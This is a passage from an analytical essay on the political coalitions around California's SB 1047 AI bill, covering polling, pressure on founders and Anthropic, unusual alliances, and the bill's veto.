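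These results don't show what libertarians thought, because the pollsters reported answers by party and not by opinion of free markets. Republicans are a rough substitute at best. In the joint poll, 53 percent of them supported the bill, compared with 68 percent of Democrats. Republicans were much less supportive of new bureaucracy. In the July poll, only 36 percent of them wanted a Frontier Model Division, compared with 68 percent of Democrats.

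### Tech workers are not a sample of libertarians

In the July poll, people who worked in the technology industry favoured SB 1047 by 64 percent to 17. Supporters liked this figure because it seemed to show that the industry's leaders didn't speak for their own staff. However, the detailed results from AIPI (2024) suggest that the figure does not reflect support among Silicon Valley's libertarians.

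Seventy-one percent of the tech workers wanted the new Frontier Model Division, compared with 51 percent of everyone else. Sixty-five percent wanted cloud companies to track who was building AI models, which is probably the part of the bill libertarians would like least. Nineteen percent of tech workers told AIPI the bill was too aggressive, while 31 percent said it wasn't aggressive enough. People who oppose most regulation but make an exception for catastrophes wouldn't usually give these answers.

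The numbers are also uncertain. AIPI doesn't report how many tech workers it interviewed. Its margin of error for the whole sample was 5.2 points, so if a tenth of the sample worked in tech, the margin for that group would be roughly 16 points. The 47-point lead would still exceed that margin, but the 20-point gap over the Frontier Model Division would only just exceed it.

The category "works in tech" can include a payroll clerk at Google, a union member in a warehouse and the founder of an AI startup, and there is no reason to expect them to share a philosophy. Many tech workers in California are Democrats who would have supported the bill for the same reasons as other Democrats.

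### The cost of saying so

Some founders may have supported the bill and kept quiet. McLau announced his position by joking that he was coming out of the closet, and mentioned a general stigma against AI founders who support regulation. Daniel Eth, an AI researcher who favoured the bill, replied that many people at the big laboratories liked his posts about it but said nothing in public. One researcher at a leading AI company anonymously told The American Prospect that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad".

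The best-documented pressure was on Anthropic. After the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, one prominent opponent called for a boycott in a post with more than 600,000 views. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned Anthropic that "your API customers will notice how decelerationist you are". API customers are businesses that pay to build products on Anthropic's models, and a decelerationist wants to slow technology down. Mowshowitz read this, with good reason, as a threat.

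The hostility towards Anthropic bothered even Brian Chau, one of the bill's fiercest critics. His newsletter, From the New World, had published *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, which compared the August amendments to nuking Silicon Valley twice instead of three times. But he warned against purity spirals, in which members of a group compete to prove their loyalty and turn on anyone who seems not committed enough. He had no reason to exaggerate the problem, since the pressure was helping his side.

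Libertarians can't object to a boycott as such, because customers are free to buy from somebody else. Most libertarians would much rather people punish a company that way than ask the government to do it. But a startup founder is in a weaker position than Anthropic, because a few investors may decide whether the company survives. Mowshowitz claimed that people who voiced the wrong opinion in venture-capital circles risked losing friends and funding. He was campaigning for the bill and had an interest in making its opponents look like bullies, and it is hard to say whether anyone lost money.

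The atmosphere wasn't uniformly bad. McLau said he had talked to many opponents who were smart, patient and fair. The AI startups Imbue and Magic.dev openly backed the bill, as did the office-software company Notion. But even before the fight over Anthropic's letter, Wiener told Fortune in July 2024 that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is".

A count of public statements probably understates support among founders, but the undercount would have to be very large to change the result. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against SB 1047.

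### Strange alliances

When Musk endorsed the bill, Ball remarked that AI policy remained weird and nonpartisan. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed the bill alongside the effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, while Musk and Wiener supported it. Ball said he liked this about AI policy, and Mowshowitz agreed that everyone should want to keep it that way.

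The opposing alliance is less strange given the districts its Democrats represent. Pelosi represents San Francisco, and three of the other Democrats in Congress who asked for a veto, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represent parts of Silicon Valley. The American Prospect calculated that those three had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors, software companies and their employees. Members of Congress often defend the biggest industry in their district, though the donations don't prove that anyone changed a vote. The supporters' alliance was odder, since it put Musk on the same side as the Service Employees International Union.

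Ball had been less positive about the bill's supporters earlier that August. *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball's article in Pirate Wires, claimed that almost everyone relevant outside the effective altruism community had opposed the bill for months. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. Ball's claim was too strong even before Musk and McLau spoke up, unless "relevant" excludes ordinary voters.

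Musk, Alexander and Mowshowitz had all worried about AI long before SB 1047 existed, and they came to the bill through that worry rather than through the free-market movement. They brought hardly anyone from that movement with them. The supporters divided people who were already arguing about AI risk, many of whom happened to favor free markets.

This also explains why Mowshowitz wrote that the online debate had always been "between libertarians and more extreme libertarians". It must have looked that way to him, since his main opponents were people like Ball, who agreed with him about housing and nuclear power, and he spent a lot of time arguing with venture capitalists. He added that everyone involved hated regulation and that, to his regret, the public did not.

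The polls support that last part, but the rest describes only one part of the online debate. Aaronson and Labenz were both prominent online supporters, and neither argued as a libertarian. Labenz wanted application developers to carry more responsibility. The unions, Hollywood actors and computer scientists who backed the bill weren't libertarians, and Google and Meta had reason to oppose it whatever their philosophy, because its rules would have applied to them.

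### Did the split change any votes?

The supporters probably didn't change the result in the legislature. The Senate passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, before Musk, McLau and Harvey announced their support. Democrats held about three quarters of the seats in the Assembly and could pass the bill without Republican votes. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the Assembly vote bipartisan, and The American Prospect counted at least two Republicans in favour in the first tally. Musk's post two days before the vote is unlikely to have persuaded either of them.

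Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to about nine by the end of August, after months of campaigning by the industry and free-market groups. Opponents also influenced the text, and Labenz thought Ball and other critics deserved credit for improving the bill, even though they still didn't support it. Free-market critics may well have done more to shape SB 1047 than its free-market supporters did, although Mowshowitz's suggestions in May closely resembled two of the June amendments.

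Alexander hoped that Musk's support would dispel the idea that the bill was a nanny-state project. That might have worked on a Republican governor, but Newsom was a Democrat, and Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July. In the joint poll, 68 percent of Democrats backed the bill itself, but only 50 percent sided with its supporters in the question that named Musk among them and Pelosi among the critics. Among Republicans, the share fell only from 53 to 47 percent. The two questions also presented different arguments, so Musk's name may not have caused the drop, but it clearly didn't win over many Democrats.

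Newsom didn't mention divided libertarians in his veto message, and hardly any libertarian would share his main complaint, that the bill ignored smaller models. He did notice the lobbying, and according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, he remarked that the bill "had created its own weather system". Alexander blamed rich technology investors with ties to Newsom, above all Ron Conway, a Newsom ally and donor who reportedly lobbied against the bill, though Alexander admitted he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed it. He thought the bill was defeated because such people had spent decades building political influence, while its supporters had barely existed as a political force.
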